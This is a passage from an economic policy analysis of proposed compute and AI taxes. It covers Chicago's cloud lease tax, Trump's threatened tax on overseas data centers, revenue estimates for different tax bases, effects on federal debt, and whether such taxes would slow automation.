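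A 20% tax on the computing alone would also collect $20 without cascading. The objection to that tax is that it would cause the waste described in the earlier example.

Albrecht exaggerates how much a compute tax would build up when he compares it to tariffs on car parts, which he says can turn a 10% tariff into a 30% tax on the finished car. In the example here, a single 10% tax on computing adds $10 to the price of a $400 product, or 2.5%. If each later seller raised its price in proportion to its costs, the final price would rise by 10%. It would rise by more than that only if the government taxed the same computing more than once.

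### Where the theorem may not fit AI

AI fits some of the theorem's conditions poorly, including the one about profits. A chip maker with few rivals may charge $100 for a chip that costs $40 to develop and make. If it absorbed a $10 tax, its profit per chip would fall from $60 to $50, and its customers would buy the same number of chips at the same price. But it would probably pass on part of the tax. Korinek and Lockwood would tax such monopoly profits directly, which is better because it gives the company no reason to raise the price.

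Michel thinks that existing taxes on profits and capital income already do this. The top combined federal rate on corporate profits, including shareholders' tax on dividends, is about 40%, but the theorem requires the government to take all of an unusually high profit. This gap is a reason to raise taxes on exceptional profits first, and to tax chips only if those profits prove too hard to measure. Gordon and Patel warn that the current tax system has trouble capturing windfalls.

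The condition about workers fails more clearly. A translator and a plumber who each earn $60,000 pay the same income tax. If AI cuts the translator's pay and raises the plumber's, the government can't easily tax the two occupations at different rates, and people would relabel their jobs if it tried. A tax on AI could narrow the gap by changing their pay before tax. *Optimal Inefficient Production* (Jacobs, 2015) shows that the theorem generally doesn't hold when people differ in what they are good at producing. In the model in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026), a tax on AI becomes worthwhile once office workers start to consider manual jobs.

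Korinek has argued, with the economist Joseph Stiglitz, that a tax on labor-replacing technology can steer inventors toward tools that help workers. In their paper, he and Lockwood accept that a compute or token tax could do the same until AI has made most labor nearly worthless. Their advice to leave compute untaxed is therefore about raising revenue. Commentators often quote it as if it also settled whether to slow automation, as the Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* does.

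They also leave harm to other people out of their analysis. A data center's noise and emissions would justify a tax on the damage itself. Lost jobs may cause a less obvious harm. Faivre and Cen cite an argument by Falk and Tsoukalas that a company that lays off workers ignores the sales other companies lose when those workers spend less. If they are right, the tax should fall on layoffs or automation, and computing is only a rough stand-in for either.

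Taxing only final consumers still leaves a gap, because governments don't tax everything consumers buy. Most American states charge no sales tax on legal services, for example. If a law firm buys AI tax-free and sells untaxed advice, the state collects no consumption tax on the AI. Diamond and Mirrlees discuss a similar case, small farmers whose sales to consumers are hard to tax, and suggest treating the farmers as consumers. By that logic, a state that doesn't tax legal advice should tax the law firm's AI. This is probably the best argument for taxing some business use, and it follows from the theorem that critics cite against it.

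### Albrecht, Michel and the defenders of input taxes

Albrecht calls a compute tax "about as bad as a tax can be". Besides the theorem on inputs, he relies on the Chamley-Judd result that a government should not tax capital at all in the long run. Investors who can move their money or stop saving will do so until their after-tax return recovers, and workers then earn less because they have fewer tools. Michel makes the same argument and cites a review that found 1% more capital per worker raises wages by about 3%.

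Michel's figure for the effect of capital on wages is hard to accept. It is standard economics that more capital raises wages, but Michel's figure is roughly nine times as large as the effect in the production function that Korinek and Lockwood use. There, with capital receiving a third of income, 1% more capital raises wages by about a third of 1%.

The argument also assumes that workers need the machines. In December 2025, according to TaxProf Blog, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that advanced robotics and AI would undermine the usual case against taxing capital. Albrecht replied that the case holds as long as robots have not completely taken over.

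He overstates his case, though, when he lists easy substitution between machines and workers as a reason that a capital tax hurts workers. If a machine could do everything a worker does, the worker would produce just as much with fewer machines, and wages would not fall. The mobility of capital is a better reason, because investors who leave no longer pay tax there.

Defenders of input taxes also argue that such taxes are practical. Kritik Bakış's *The Case for Taxing AI* (2025) recommends taxing energy, chips or computing time because they are AI's most tangible inputs. A government facing sudden mass unemployment could tax them quickly, whereas a national consumption tax would take years to set up and might never pass Congress. A low input tax can be better than waiting for an ideal tax, particularly since the waste from a tax grows roughly with the square of its rate. A 2% tax would cause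 about a hundredth of the waste of a 20% tax.

Albrecht doubts that the tax would stay simple. Medical research, climate modeling and national security would all have a case for an exemption, and each exemption would attract lobbyists. A broad consumption tax avoids much of this because the government doesn't need to know whether a person or an AI made the product. A special tax on consumer AI services lacks that advantage. A state that taxed AI tutors but not human ones would have to define AI, and would push parents toward human tutors for no good reason.

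Several opponents of a compute tax would accept the broad version. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, told Bloomberg Government that a new way to generate income and consumption is no reason to stop taxing them. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, lists taxing AI services at the final sale among the more moderate options, but thinks it is too soon to choose one.

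### Chicago's tax on cloud services

Chicago already taxes cloud computing at the point of sale, and its rate is higher than in any of the main proposals for taxing data centers' power or receipts. The city's Personal Property Lease Transaction Tax originally applied to rentals of physical things such as equipment. The city treats a cloud service as a rental too, because the customer uses the provider's computer without taking possession of it.

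The rate has risen quickly. Avalara's *Chicago’s Lease Transaction Tax broadened* (2016) records a special rate of 5.25% for many cloud products from January 2016, when the rate for most other rentals was 9%. The rate was 11% by 2025 and has been 15% of the price for all leases since January 1, 2026, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Illinois* (2025). EY (2026) confirms that the tax covers cloud infrastructure as well as software.

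A Chicago customer who rents a processor for $3 an hour therefore owes 45 cents, compared with 9 cents under a 3% version of Wyden's tax and 1.65 cents under Virginia's. The Illinois Policy Institute's *Using Microsoft, Salesforce, ChatGPT will cost more under Johnson’s Cloud Tax*, which opposes the tax, lists ChatGPT and Amazon Web Services among the taxed services. The city expected the whole tax, which also covers rentals unrelated to computing, to raise $1.1 billion a year at the 14% rate the mayor first proposed. At 15%, it would raise nearly $1.2 billion if customers rented as much as before.

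Chicago has avoided the measurement problems of a token tax by taxing the price customers pay. Customers legally owe the tax on what they use in the city, even if they rent it elsewhere, so a business might avoid it by moving its staff to a suburb but not by moving the servers to Wisconsin.

But the city does not follow Korinek and Lockwood's main rule. The Sales Tax Institute's *Chicago Personal Property Lease Transaction Tax Rate Increases in 2026* (2025) explains that the tax applies to both businesses and individuals. The Chicago Department of Finance announced an exemption for certain small new businesses starting in 2016, but an established company that spends $100,000 on cloud software owes $15,000. If the company sells furniture, it will try to recover that money by raising its prices, and its customers will then pay sales tax on the higher prices. If it is a law firm, its clients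 pay no sales tax on its advice, so the $15,000 does not cascade. Chicago could come much closer to the theorem by exempting the furniture company and continuing to tax the law firm.

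## Computing done abroad: President Trump's threatened tax on overseas data centers

Most of the proposed taxes would fall on computing done in the United States. But at a White House press conference on November 20, 2026, President Trump threatened American companies that build data centers in other countries with "a tremendous tax". He added that he hadn't yet told his own officials.

### What Trump announced

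Trump said only that US companies would pay. He didn't say how the tax would work, which companies would owe it or when it might start (Mollman, 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*). The tax could be a share of construction costs, receipts or profits. He spoke of building data centers, which suggests that he meant new ones, but Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle already have some abroad. *Trump announces plan to tax US companies that build data centers abroad* (Deutscher, 2026) notes that it is also unclear whether the tax would apply only to AI. Cloud companies' foreign data centers often run AI alongside ordinary work.

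Trump wavered between a tax and a ban. He said companies would not be allowed to build abroad, then said, "If they do that, they can." His one example was a data center in Finland, which he said he was not allowing. He didn't name the company, but Stan (2026), in *Trump says he will tax US companies that build data centres abroad*, notes that Google announced a €13 billion investment in four Finnish sites in September.

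Trump named no legal authority for the tax either. *Trump floats major tax on U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas* (Bragg, 2026) notes that Congress has the power to tax and that he didn't say whether he would ask it to act. He has used existing law to put tariffs on imported chips, but those tariffs might not apply to a data center in Finland, because its chips may never enter the United States and its output arrives over a cable. Export controls would give him more leverage, because the government can refuse to license advanced chips for a foreign site, but that would be a ban and would raise no money.

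Trump wants the tax to keep American companies' data centers in the United States, as Hale (2026) reports in *'We're going to keep it all in this country'*. He said that China would otherwise "take all of them". If the tax fully achieved this aim, it would collect nothing, because no American company would build abroad. Trump does not object to charging data centers at home. He urged communities to bargain with developers, and praised a project in Louisiana whose builders, he said, pay teachers $50,000.

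Trump's threatened tax would probably bring less data center construction to the United States than he hopes. American companies often build data centers abroad to serve nearby customers or to comply with laws that require data to be processed locally. If the tax made those projects unprofitable, a foreign company, possibly a Chinese one, could build in their place.

Early reports include no response from the companies to the tax itself. Inquisitr's *Trump threatens 'tremendous tax' on companies building data centers abroad* (2026) cites The Verge's view that Trump may find it harder to impose the tax once Democrats control Congress in January. The White House repeated his remarks in a summary of the briefing but set out no policy that day and doesn't appear to have published any details since.

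### Where the machines are or where the customer is

Every compute tax needs a rule for computing that crosses a border. The tax can depend on where the machines are, as Wyden's receipts tax would and Virginia's electricity tax does, or on where the customer is, as Chicago's cloud tax does.

Suppose an American company sells $100 million of computing a year from Virginia or Finland, to customers in the United States or Germany. The table applies a 3% tax on receipts under each rule. The last column uses the same rate and base for Trump's idea, although he gave neither.

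| Data center | Customer | Tax where the machines are ($ million) | Tax where the customer is ($ million) | Tax on American companies' foreign data centers ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | American | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Virginia | German | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Finland | American | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Finland | German | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The company saves $3 million by serving its American customers from Finland if the tax depends on where the machines are, but nothing if it depends on where the customers are. If Congress adopted both Wyden's tax and Trump's, the company would owe $3 million wherever it built the data center. A Finnish company with the same data center would owe nothing, so an American company might avoid the tax by renting from a Finnish one.

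A tax based on the customer's location also applies indirectly to training done abroad. If a company trains a model in Finland and sells it to Americans, the price has to cover the cost of the training, and the tax applies to the whole price. But the government would have to collect the tax from foreign sellers, and a multinational bank with staff in 20 countries could claim that it used the model mostly outside the United States.

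The better rule depends on what the tax is for. A charge for local costs should be based on where the data center is, because a data center in Virginia strains the local grid just as much when all its customers are German. If the tax is meant to replace revenue from taxes on American workers' wages, it should depend on the customer's location, since an American employer can replace workers with a model that runs in Finland.

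### Whether a US tax would drive AI abroad

Opponents of a compute tax often warn that it would push AI out of the country. Lautz and colleagues at the Tax Foundation note that neither Warner's bill nor Wyden's proposal covers investment outside the United States. They argue that both could send data centers overseas, and that other AI investment might follow. PYMNTS reported a similar warning from Pascual Restrepo about heavy taxation.

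Two similar warnings concern obstacles to construction rather than a tax. ITIF says AI companies are already looking at sites abroad, particularly in Brazil and Mexico, but blames American policymakers' resistance to data centers. Scott Lincicome of Cato, whom Leddy quotes, predicts that the business will move overseas if the United States blocks data centers.

Wyden's staff suggest that "non-tax barriers" would keep many companies from leaving, and point to America's lead in advanced data centers. They don't name the barriers or estimate how strong they are, but a rough calculation shows that even weak barriers would outweigh a low tax.

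The processor from the earlier examples rents for $3 an hour and draws 1.5 kilowatts. Moving it abroad would save its owner 9 cents an hour under a 3% receipts tax. If electricity there cost 6 cents more per kilowatt-hour, the owner would spend that 9 cents on power. Over a three-year life, a 3% tax equals about 33 days of rent, so a company that left its new chips idle for five weeks while it waited for a foreign power connection would also lose more than it saved.

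At a 10% rate, electricity would have to cost 20 cents more, or the delay would have to last almost four months. Restrepo's warning about heavy taxation is therefore much more plausible than the same warning about a 3% tax.

#### Power, permits, chips and distance

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that the United States had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in May 2025, and that American projects move faster than those in most other countries. But it calls this lead fragile, because constraints from the grid, permitting rules and political opposition are tightening.

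Those limits could drive more companies abroad than a low tax would. Bragg cites a Ballotpedia count in which voters favored limiting data centers in 52 of 53 ballot measures through November 2026. In September, Trump wrote that Google wanted to build in Finland because it found American permits too hard to get, according to ServerNews' *Дональд Трамп «не рад» плану Google развивать ИИ в Финляндии* (2026).

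A bill that the Senate passed the day before Trump's press conference might therefore serve his aim better than a tax. It would speed up permits for power plants and transmission lines, and would make data centers pay for their energy and for upgrades to the transmission network (Daly and Cooper, 2026, *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*). The bill now goes to the House.

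Chip export rules make foreign sites riskier. Since November, data centers anywhere in the world have needed an American license to supply large amounts of advanced computing to companies based in China, according to Semblen's *Trump Threatens Tax on Overseas Data Centers* (2026). Deutscher reports that at least two chipmakers suspended some shipments in response. The rule also addresses Trump's worry about China more directly than his tax would, since Chinese companies have reportedly trained models in data centers in countries such as Malaysia.

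Distance matters for some kinds of computing. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a round trip between Virginia and Finland takes at least 70 milliseconds. That delay can spoil a video game, but someone waiting several seconds for a chatbot's answer would hardly notice it. Training a model doesn't need to happen near customers, which probably makes it the easiest work to move abroad.

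#### How far taxes have moved data centers

There is little good evidence on whether taxes drive data centers abroad. Within the United States, tax breaks and construction often go together. Virginia, which exempts servers from sales tax, issued 54 permits for new data centers in 2025, 28 of them for Amazon, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tax Laws Boost Return-on-Investment for Data Centers (Correct)*. But the state also has fast networks and many existing data centers, and the count can't show how many companies would have come without the exemption. Even a large effect would be weak evidence about moves abroad, because companies can choose another state more easily than another country.

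A sharp tax increase would be a better test. In 2025 Henrico County, Virginia, raised its yearly tax on data center equipment from 40 cents to $2.60 per $100 of assessed value, according to the AI Now Institute's *Institute Aggressive Taxation on Hyperscaler Data Centers*. On equipment assessed at $1 billion, the yearly bill rose from $4 million to $26 million. Researchers could compare data center construction in Henrico since the increase with construction in neighboring counties.

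American companies are building data centers abroad. The New Republic reports that Mexico's data center capacity grew 142% between 2024 and 2026, and that analysts expect Brazil's market for the largest data centers to reach $6.46 billion by 2030. The Brazilian figure is about 1% of the $670 billion that the Carnegie Endowment expects the biggest American technology companies to spend on computing clusters in 2026 alone. The New Republic considers a wholesale move south unrealistic. These projects also don't show that taxes drove companies out, since no federal compute tax existed.

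The most detailed forecast is *Applying Semiconductor Tariffs to Data Centers Would Cost the U.S. $90 Billion* (2026), from the industry group CCIA. It estimates that a 25% tariff on imported chips and servers would raise the cost of building an American data center by 15.6% and lead companies to cancel, delay or relocate about 20% of the construction they have planned through 2030.

| Type of builder | Share of planned construction | Share canceled, delayed or moved | Contribution to the total |
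|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers using their own money | 60% | 10% | 6% |
| Independent developers and AI cloud companies | 30% | 40% | 12% |
| Other companies | 10% | 20% | 2% |

Independent developers are more sensitive to the extra cost because they borrow heavily and it could use up most of their expected return. That is a good reason to expect different reactions, but the percentages in the third column look like judgments rather than measurements. CCIA also doesn't separate projects that would move abroad from those that would start later or never start. Even on CCIA's figures, four-fifths of planned construction would go ahead on time in the United States after a cost increase several times as large as the loss of bonus depreciation.

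A compute tax of a few percent would probably move some training abroad, along with some projects by heavily indebted developers, but the evidence doesn't support the claim that it would move the industry as a whole.

### Foreign data centers and data centers in space

Wyden's August white paper leaves open how to treat foreign data centers that serve Americans. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff write that the issue "merits further consideration" and that the answer should take the non-tax barriers into account. If those barriers are strong enough, Congress could leave foreign data centers untaxed and lose little revenue.

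The staff have already chosen a rule for data centers in space, whose operators would owe the tax on services they provide to US customers. If an operator claimed that its satellite was a foreign asset, American customers would have to withhold tax from their payments, so the government could collect it without having any power over the operator. At a withholding rate of 3%, for example, a customer with a $1 million bill would pay the operator $970,000 and send $30,000 to the Treasury.

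The rule depends on where the customers are, while the rest of Wyden's tax depends on where the machines are. A company that served German customers from Virginia would owe the tax, but apparently it would owe nothing if it served them from orbit. This gives satellites an odd advantage, though it will matter only if computing in space becomes cheap enough to compete with computing on the ground.

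Congress could apply the same withholding rule to Finland. It would work best for large business customers that rent computing directly, because they keep records and the tax authorities can audit them. People with $20 chatbot subscriptions are unlikely to send the Treasury the 60 cents they would owe. The rule would also miss an American AI company that answered its customers from its own Finnish data center, because nobody pays for the use of that data center. To close that gap, Congress would need to extend Wyden's deemed minimum to the part of a foreign data center's work that serves Americans. A company could also pay tax twice if Finland taxed the same computing.

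### What other governments are planning

If other countries taxed computing too, companies would gain less by leaving the United States. Few countries seem close to introducing such a tax. In May, Bloomberg Government described most proposals around the world as vague. Pasquale Tridico, a member of the European Parliament, called in 2024 for a Europe-wide tax on AI but admitted that he wasn't sure how to levy it.

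The roughly 170 countries with a value-added tax have an easier option. Sean Bray of the Tax Foundation, who opposes special taxes on AI, suggested that they extend it to digital services it doesn't yet cover. They would generally charge it based on the customer's location, so companies would have little reason to move their servers.

Finland planned to raise data centers' electricity tax in July 2026, and Google announced its €13 billion investment there two months later. One project proves little, but the planned increase evidently didn't deter Google.

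Argentina wants to attract data centers with lower taxes. A government bill would cut the income tax rate to 15% for AI data centers and other strategic industries, according to Universidad Austral's *Mega AI data centers* (2026). Paying that rate instead of the American rate of 21% would save the Tax Foundation's $1 billion model data center about $2 million, or less than 1% of its revenue.

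## How much each tax base could raise

Even if no company moved abroad, a compute tax at the rates lawmakers have proposed would raise little compared with the federal budget. According to the writer Benjamin Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue of $100 billion a year by July 2026. A 3% tax on that sum, the starting rate on revenue in Casar's bill, would raise about $3 billion. The federal government collects that much in payroll taxes about every 15 hours. It borrows that much about every 13 hours, judging by the $1.99 trillion deficit reported in BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises* (2026).

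### Six bases compared

In this table, P marks a published figure or estimate, and C marks a calculation from published figures or stated assumptions. The calculations assume that nobody buys less because of the tax.

| Tax base | Size of the base | Yearly yield | Estimates by others | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment purchases | $384 billion a year (P) | 1%: $3.8 billion (C) | Warner's bill: $29.9 billion over ten years (P) | Includes office computers; purchases swing widely |
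| Electricity | 250–360 billion kWh a year (C) | 1%: $0.2–0.3 billion (C); 1 cent per kWh: $2.5–3.6 billion (C) | Salinas's bill: $1.76 billion a year (P) | Nobody measures data centers' use comprehensively |
| Data center receipts | About $200 billion a year (C) | 1%: $2 billion (C) | None known | Infers receipts from the cost of equipment |
| Tokens | 18 quadrillion a year in late 2025 (C) | 50 cents per million: $9 billion (C) | Cuban: about $10 billion a year (P) | Old count that includes foreign and exempt use |
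| AI revenue | $100 billion a year for OpenAI and Anthropic (P) | 1%: $1 billion (C) | None known | Omits other AI companies; includes foreign customers |
| Final consumer sales of AI | $12 billion a year (C) | 1%: $0.1 billion (C) | None known | The number of subscribers is a guess |

The equipment figure, from the Federal Reserve's *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, is the yearly rate of US business investment in computers in early 2026. The largest hyperscalers expect to spend more than $800 billion on capital projects this year. A 1% tax on that total would raise over $8 billion, but it includes spending on buildings and sites abroad.

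Data center receipts are harder to estimate because the largest operators use much of their computing capacity themselves. In Walczak's model data center, yearly receipts equal 22% of the original investment. If spending continues at its early-2026 pace, American businesses will have spent about $980 billion on computers and data center buildings from 2024 through 2026. At 22%, that would yield $215 billion in receipts a year. The table rounds this down because the spending includes some office computers.

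The consumer figure assumes that 50 million Americans pay $20 a month for a chatbot. Even with three times as many subscribers, a 5% sales tax would raise less than $2 billion a year. The broad consumption tax that Korinek and Lockwood prefer would raise far more. Their figures imply that consumption is about two-thirds of the economy, or at least $20 trillion a year, so each percentage point of tax would raise around $200 billion if it covered all consumption. Real consumption taxes raise much less because they exempt many things, such as rent.

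Congress could not simply add up the yields in the table, because the same money passes through several of the bases on its way from the customer to the chip maker.

The tax base normally grows along the supply chain, since each business adds value to what it buys. In 2026, however, investors are paying for servers well ahead of the sales they hope for, so a 1% tax on equipment would raise nearly four times as much as a 1% tax on the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. The gap would narrow if the AI revenue of Google, Microsoft and others were included, or if construction slumped.

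### How the bases change over time

Equipment purchases are probably the least reliable base. US investment in computers fell 11% between the third quarters of 2022 and 2023, after a slump in technology shares, then rose to more than two and a half times that level by early 2026. If Congress used a tax on these purchases to pay for a permanent program, the program could run short of money when the boom ended.

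Some of the recent growth reflects higher prices. The export price of South Korean memory chips rose 28% between January 2025 and May 2026, according to the Federal Reserve data. Over a longer period, however, computing has become cheaper. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, cost about $38 per trillion operations per second, compared with $15 for the B200, released in early 2025. A percentage tax on chips would therefore raise less than half as much per unit of computing capacity as it would have in 2020.

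Electricity use should be steadier, because operators keep running their servers after they stop buying new ones. A tax of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour would raise $3.3 billion to $5.8 billion a year at the level of use that Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory expected by 2028.

The bases can also move in different directions. Suppose that over three years token use grows 20-fold, the price of a token falls by 90%, the electricity needed for each token falls by 85%, and equipment purchases fall by 30%. An electricity tax would then raise three times as much and a percentage tax on AI revenue twice as much, while an equipment tax would raise 30% less.

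If token use grew 20-fold while the price per token fell by 90%, a fixed charge per token would in theory raise 20 times as much money. But the charge would also rise from 3% of the price to 30%, and customers might not use 20 times as many tokens at that rate. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) favors a levy of about 3% on revenue. In its economic model, the lasting profit from AI goes to the owner of the AI model and the brand, and revenue tracks that profit much more closely than a token count does.

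Even if AI companies' revenue doubled every year, a 3% tax on it would take about six years to raise a tenth of what payroll taxes raise now. The companies would by then be selling $6 trillion a year, close to a fifth of today's economy.

### Raising the rate

Congress could raise more revenue with a higher rate, but customers would use less AI. Gordon and Patel argue that the goals of revenue and deterrence therefore conflict. How much they conflict depends on how strongly customers react to the price.

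Suppose customers spend $100 billion a year on AI before the tax and providers pass on all of it. If *t* is the tax rate and *e* measures how strongly customers respond, then:

Revenue = *t* × $100 billion × (1 + *t*)^(−*e*)

*e* is roughly the percentage by which use falls when the price rises by 1%. The table uses assumed values of 0.5 for a weak response and 3 for a strong one.

| Tax rate | Fall in use, weak response | Revenue, weak response | Fall in use, strong response | Revenue, strong response |
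|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | $9.5 billion | 25% | $7.5 billion |
| 100% | 29% | $70.7 billion | 88% | $12.5 billion |

With the strong response, a tax rate ten times as high raises only two-thirds more money. A 50% tax would raise $14.8 billion, more than either rate in the table, so beyond 50% Congress would be giving up revenue to discourage AI further.

With the weak response, however, the 100% tax would reduce use by 29% and still raise $70.7 billion. Gordon and Patel are right that every lost sale is lost revenue, but a tax can both reduce use and raise revenue by a fair amount if many customers are willing to pay it. The 3% tax would reduce use by 1.5% to 8.5% and raise $2.7 billion to $3 billion.

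Companies would probably respond more strongly to the tax over time. In the first year, a company may have no good substitute for its AI provider, but within a few years it could install its own servers, particularly if the law exempted open-weight models. A 100% tax might therefore raise about $70 billion at first and closer to $12 billion later, leaving a shortfall if Congress had already committed the larger amount.

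Lower AI use could also reduce the revenue from other taxes. Suppose the strong response to the 100% tax cut the economy's income by $90 billion, which the government would have taxed at 15%. The Treasury would lose $13.5 billion from other taxes, more than the AI tax raised.

Gordon and Patel say a tax on true windfall profits avoids the conflict, because investors would have made the same investments anyway. But they think any substantial revenue from such a tax may be years away.

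### AI and the federal debt

AI could affect the budget much more through economic growth than through a special tax. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) estimated how four scenarios would affect federal debt if Congress left its policies unchanged. They started from the Congressional Budget Office's projection, which already includes a small boost from AI and shows debt rising from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% in 2056.

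| Scenario | Effect on debt after 30 years (percentage points of GDP) | Debt in 2056 (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity grows half a point faster each year, and all incomes rise in proportion | −39 | 136 |
| The same growth, but only the richest fifth gain | −49 | 126 |
| The same as the second, but about 3 million people lose work | About −49 | About 126 |
| Productivity grows a full point faster, job losses are larger and permanent, and all the gains go to owners of capital in the richest fifth | −49 | 126 |

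Debt still rises from today's level in every scenario. It ends up further below the projection in the second scenario than in the first because the richest fifth pay higher tax rates. The fourth scenario has twice the extra productivity growth of the second, and GDP ends up 35% higher than it would have without the extra growth. But debt is below the projection by the same amount as in the second scenario, because the government taxes the new income more lightly when it goes only to owners of capital.

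Very little of the improvement comes from taxes rising faster than the economy. In the first scenario, higher revenue relative to GDP accounts for only 2 of the 39 points. Another 30 come from federal spending growing more slowly than GDP. Social Security, for example, raises the benefits of people who have already retired in line with prices rather than wages. The remaining 7 come from the combined effect of higher GDP and higher interest rates on existing debt.

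Dynan and colleagues warn that the spending part may not be real. Congress has generally kept revenue, and spending outside the largest benefit programs, roughly stable relative to GDP over long periods. If that continued, retirees and public services would receive more of AI's gains, and debt would fall by less.

Muresianu has another reason to doubt that the improvement will appear. The budget office already expects productivity to grow by 1.5% to 1.7% a year, and AI may only deliver that growth. The deficit would then be no better than expected.

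Estimates of AI's effect on the federal budget over the next decade vary a lot. Third Way's *How will AI impact the federal budget* puts the reduction in debt at roughly $435 billion by 2035. *AI's $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say* (Bove, 2026) reports a much larger gain by 2036 but adds that disruption from AI could cancel more than half of it. Yale's Budget Lab, using forecasts from economists and technologists, found that AI could lower the deficit by 1.6% of GDP, or by 0.8% after allowing for damage to the labor market. According to Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026), debt stops rising relative to the economy only in the Budget Lab's most optimistic scenario, which has strong growth and no mass unemployment.

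Even the smallest of these gains is large compared with the revenue from the proposed taxes. A 3% tax would raise $3 billion a year, or $30 billion over a decade. If it slowed AI adoption enough to lose 7% of Third Way's $435 billion, the government would be no better off.

Such a tax also couldn't offset the largest revenue losses forecast. A Windfall Trust report cited by Bloomberg Government says job losses could reduce developed countries' tax revenue by as much as 15%. The US government collected $4.15 trillion in the first nine months of fiscal 2026, according to The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Nears $1.4 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). A 15% loss over that period would be about $620 billion.

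Gordon and Patel use the term "fiscal illusion" for the belief that a narrow AI tax has solved the problem. A tax can still be worth having if it pays for something specific, but $3 billion would fund only 37,500 public jobs at $80,000 each, or one for every 80 people out of work in the third scenario.

### Taxing capital income instead

For these reasons, Gordon and Patel would rather tax capital income more heavily, whether or not it comes from AI. Capital income includes profits, dividends and gains on shares. It would probably include most of the gains from AI, and Congress could tax it without defining AI or counting tokens.

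In the fourth scenario, Dynan and colleagues estimate that the government would collect only about 15% of the new capital income in tax, although the richest fifth pay an average federal rate of 25.9%. They assume that half of the income comes from new investments that earn just enough to be worth making. Those investments are taxed at about 10%, partly because businesses can deduct the cost of equipment immediately.

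The other half comes from existing assets and exceptional profits. The corporate tax takes 21% of it, and the tax on shareholders' gains takes about 9% of what remains. Together they take 28%:

1 − (1 − 0.21) × (1 − 0.09) = 0.28

The average of 10% and 28% is 19%, which they lower to 15% to allow for tax evasion.

If the government taxed the new income at 25.9%, debt would end up 94 percentage points below the projection instead of 49. It would be about 81% of GDP, which is lower than it is today. Gordon and Patel conclude that how the government taxes capital matters more for the debt than whether it taxes AI.

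This is good evidence that the gap in tax rates costs the government revenue, but Congress could expect a reform to recover only part of the 45-point difference. Dynan and colleagues get the 94 points by letting the richest fifth receive some of the new income as wages, not by raising the tax on capital. They say a higher tax on capital would reduce saving, investment and growth, and that some capital would move abroad.

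Even a tenth of that difference would be worth about 15 times as much as the 3% tax on OpenAI and Anthropic. That tax would raise about 0.01% of GDP a year, or roughly 0.3 points over 30 years if revenue grew in line with the economy. But if AI sales averaged 10% of GDP over the whole period, a 3% tax would be worth about 9 points.

#### Where capital income escapes tax

Some capital income is never subject to income tax. Suppose the founder of an AI company holds shares that cost almost nothing and are now worth $1 billion. The founder owes no tax on the gain until selling the shares. If the founder dies first, the heirs can sell them for $1 billion without owing income tax on the gain. Wamhoff and colleagues list several remedies, including a yearly tax on the increase in value of publicly traded shares and a limit on the exemption for gains held at death. They would also apply ordinary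 tax rates to the capital gains and dividends of high-income households.

Corporate profits are often taxed at low rates too. Ramzanali cites effective federal tax rates of 7.9% for Alphabet, 3.6% for Meta, 2.4% for Microsoft and 1.4% for Amazon, compared with the official rate of 21%. The Fiscal Times reports that corporate tax receipts fell by $86 billion in the first nine months of fiscal 2026. The immediate deduction for equipment probably explains some of the drop, and the government will recover that part in later years.

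Raising the corporate tax rate by one percentage point would bring in at most about $19 billion a year, judging by the $404 billion the tax was expected to raise in 2026. That is more than six times what the 3% AI tax would raise, although most of the companies paying the higher corporate rate would have little to do with AI.

Reformers disagree about the immediate deduction. Wamhoff and colleagues suggest replacing it with deductions that follow the wear on equipment. Muresianu would keep it and extend full deductions to all investment, so that the corporate tax would fall only on exceptional profits. A tax on those profits discourages investment less, so Muresianu's version is better for growth, but it needs a higher rate to raise the same money.

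A consumption tax would also reach capital income when its owners spend it. Dynan and colleagues note that this could appeal to a Congress that acts after AI's owners have made their fortunes but before they have spent much of them.

California already raises revenue from the AI boom through its existing taxes on capital income, without a special tax on AI. It taxes capital gains at the same rates as wages. Marsden (2026) reports in *The States Getting a Tax Revenue Windfall From the AI Boom* that the state's revenue projections for a three-year period have risen by $53 billion since the 2025 budget, or nearly $18 billion a year, largely because of gains on AI-related shares.

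Revenue from a tax on capital gains could disappear quickly if share prices fell, so it is no steadier than revenue from a tax on servers. California still expects deficits despite the windfall, and a legislature would be wise to save some of the money.

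## Whether the tax would slow automation

At the rates lawmakers have proposed, a compute tax would seldom keep employers from replacing workers with AI, because the tax is small compared with what an employer can save by automating a whole job. A tax that did keep employers from replacing workers could be worth having even if it raised little money.

### The employer's choice

Suppose a job pays $100,000 a year and the employer also owes 7.65% in payroll tax, so the job costs $107,650. If an AI system can do the same work for $10,000, a 3% tax adds $300. The employer saves $97,350 instead of $97,650 and still replaces the worker. The tax rate would have to be about 977% to make the two costs equal.

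A small tax on AI can stop an employer from automating a task when AI costs nearly as much as a person. Suppose one part of a job costs the employer $10,765 a year, including $765 of payroll tax, and AI could do it for $10,600. Without an AI tax, the employer automates the task to save $165. A 3% tax raises the cost of the AI to $10,918, so the employer keeps the worker. Ending the payroll tax instead would have the same effect, because the worker would then cost $600 less than the AI.

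Even in this case the tax may not prevent automation, because it applies only to the AI bill. If $6,000 of the $10,600 pays for installing the system and checking its work, a 3% tax on the other $4,600 adds $138, and the employer still automates the task.

Falling prices would also limit how long the tax delays automation. a16z estimates that the price of a given level of AI capability falls about tenfold a year, so an employer who finds AI slightly too expensive because of the tax would not have to wait long for the price to fall enough.

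| Tax on AI use | Delay if AI's price falls tenfold a year | Delay if AI's price halves each year |
|---|---|---|
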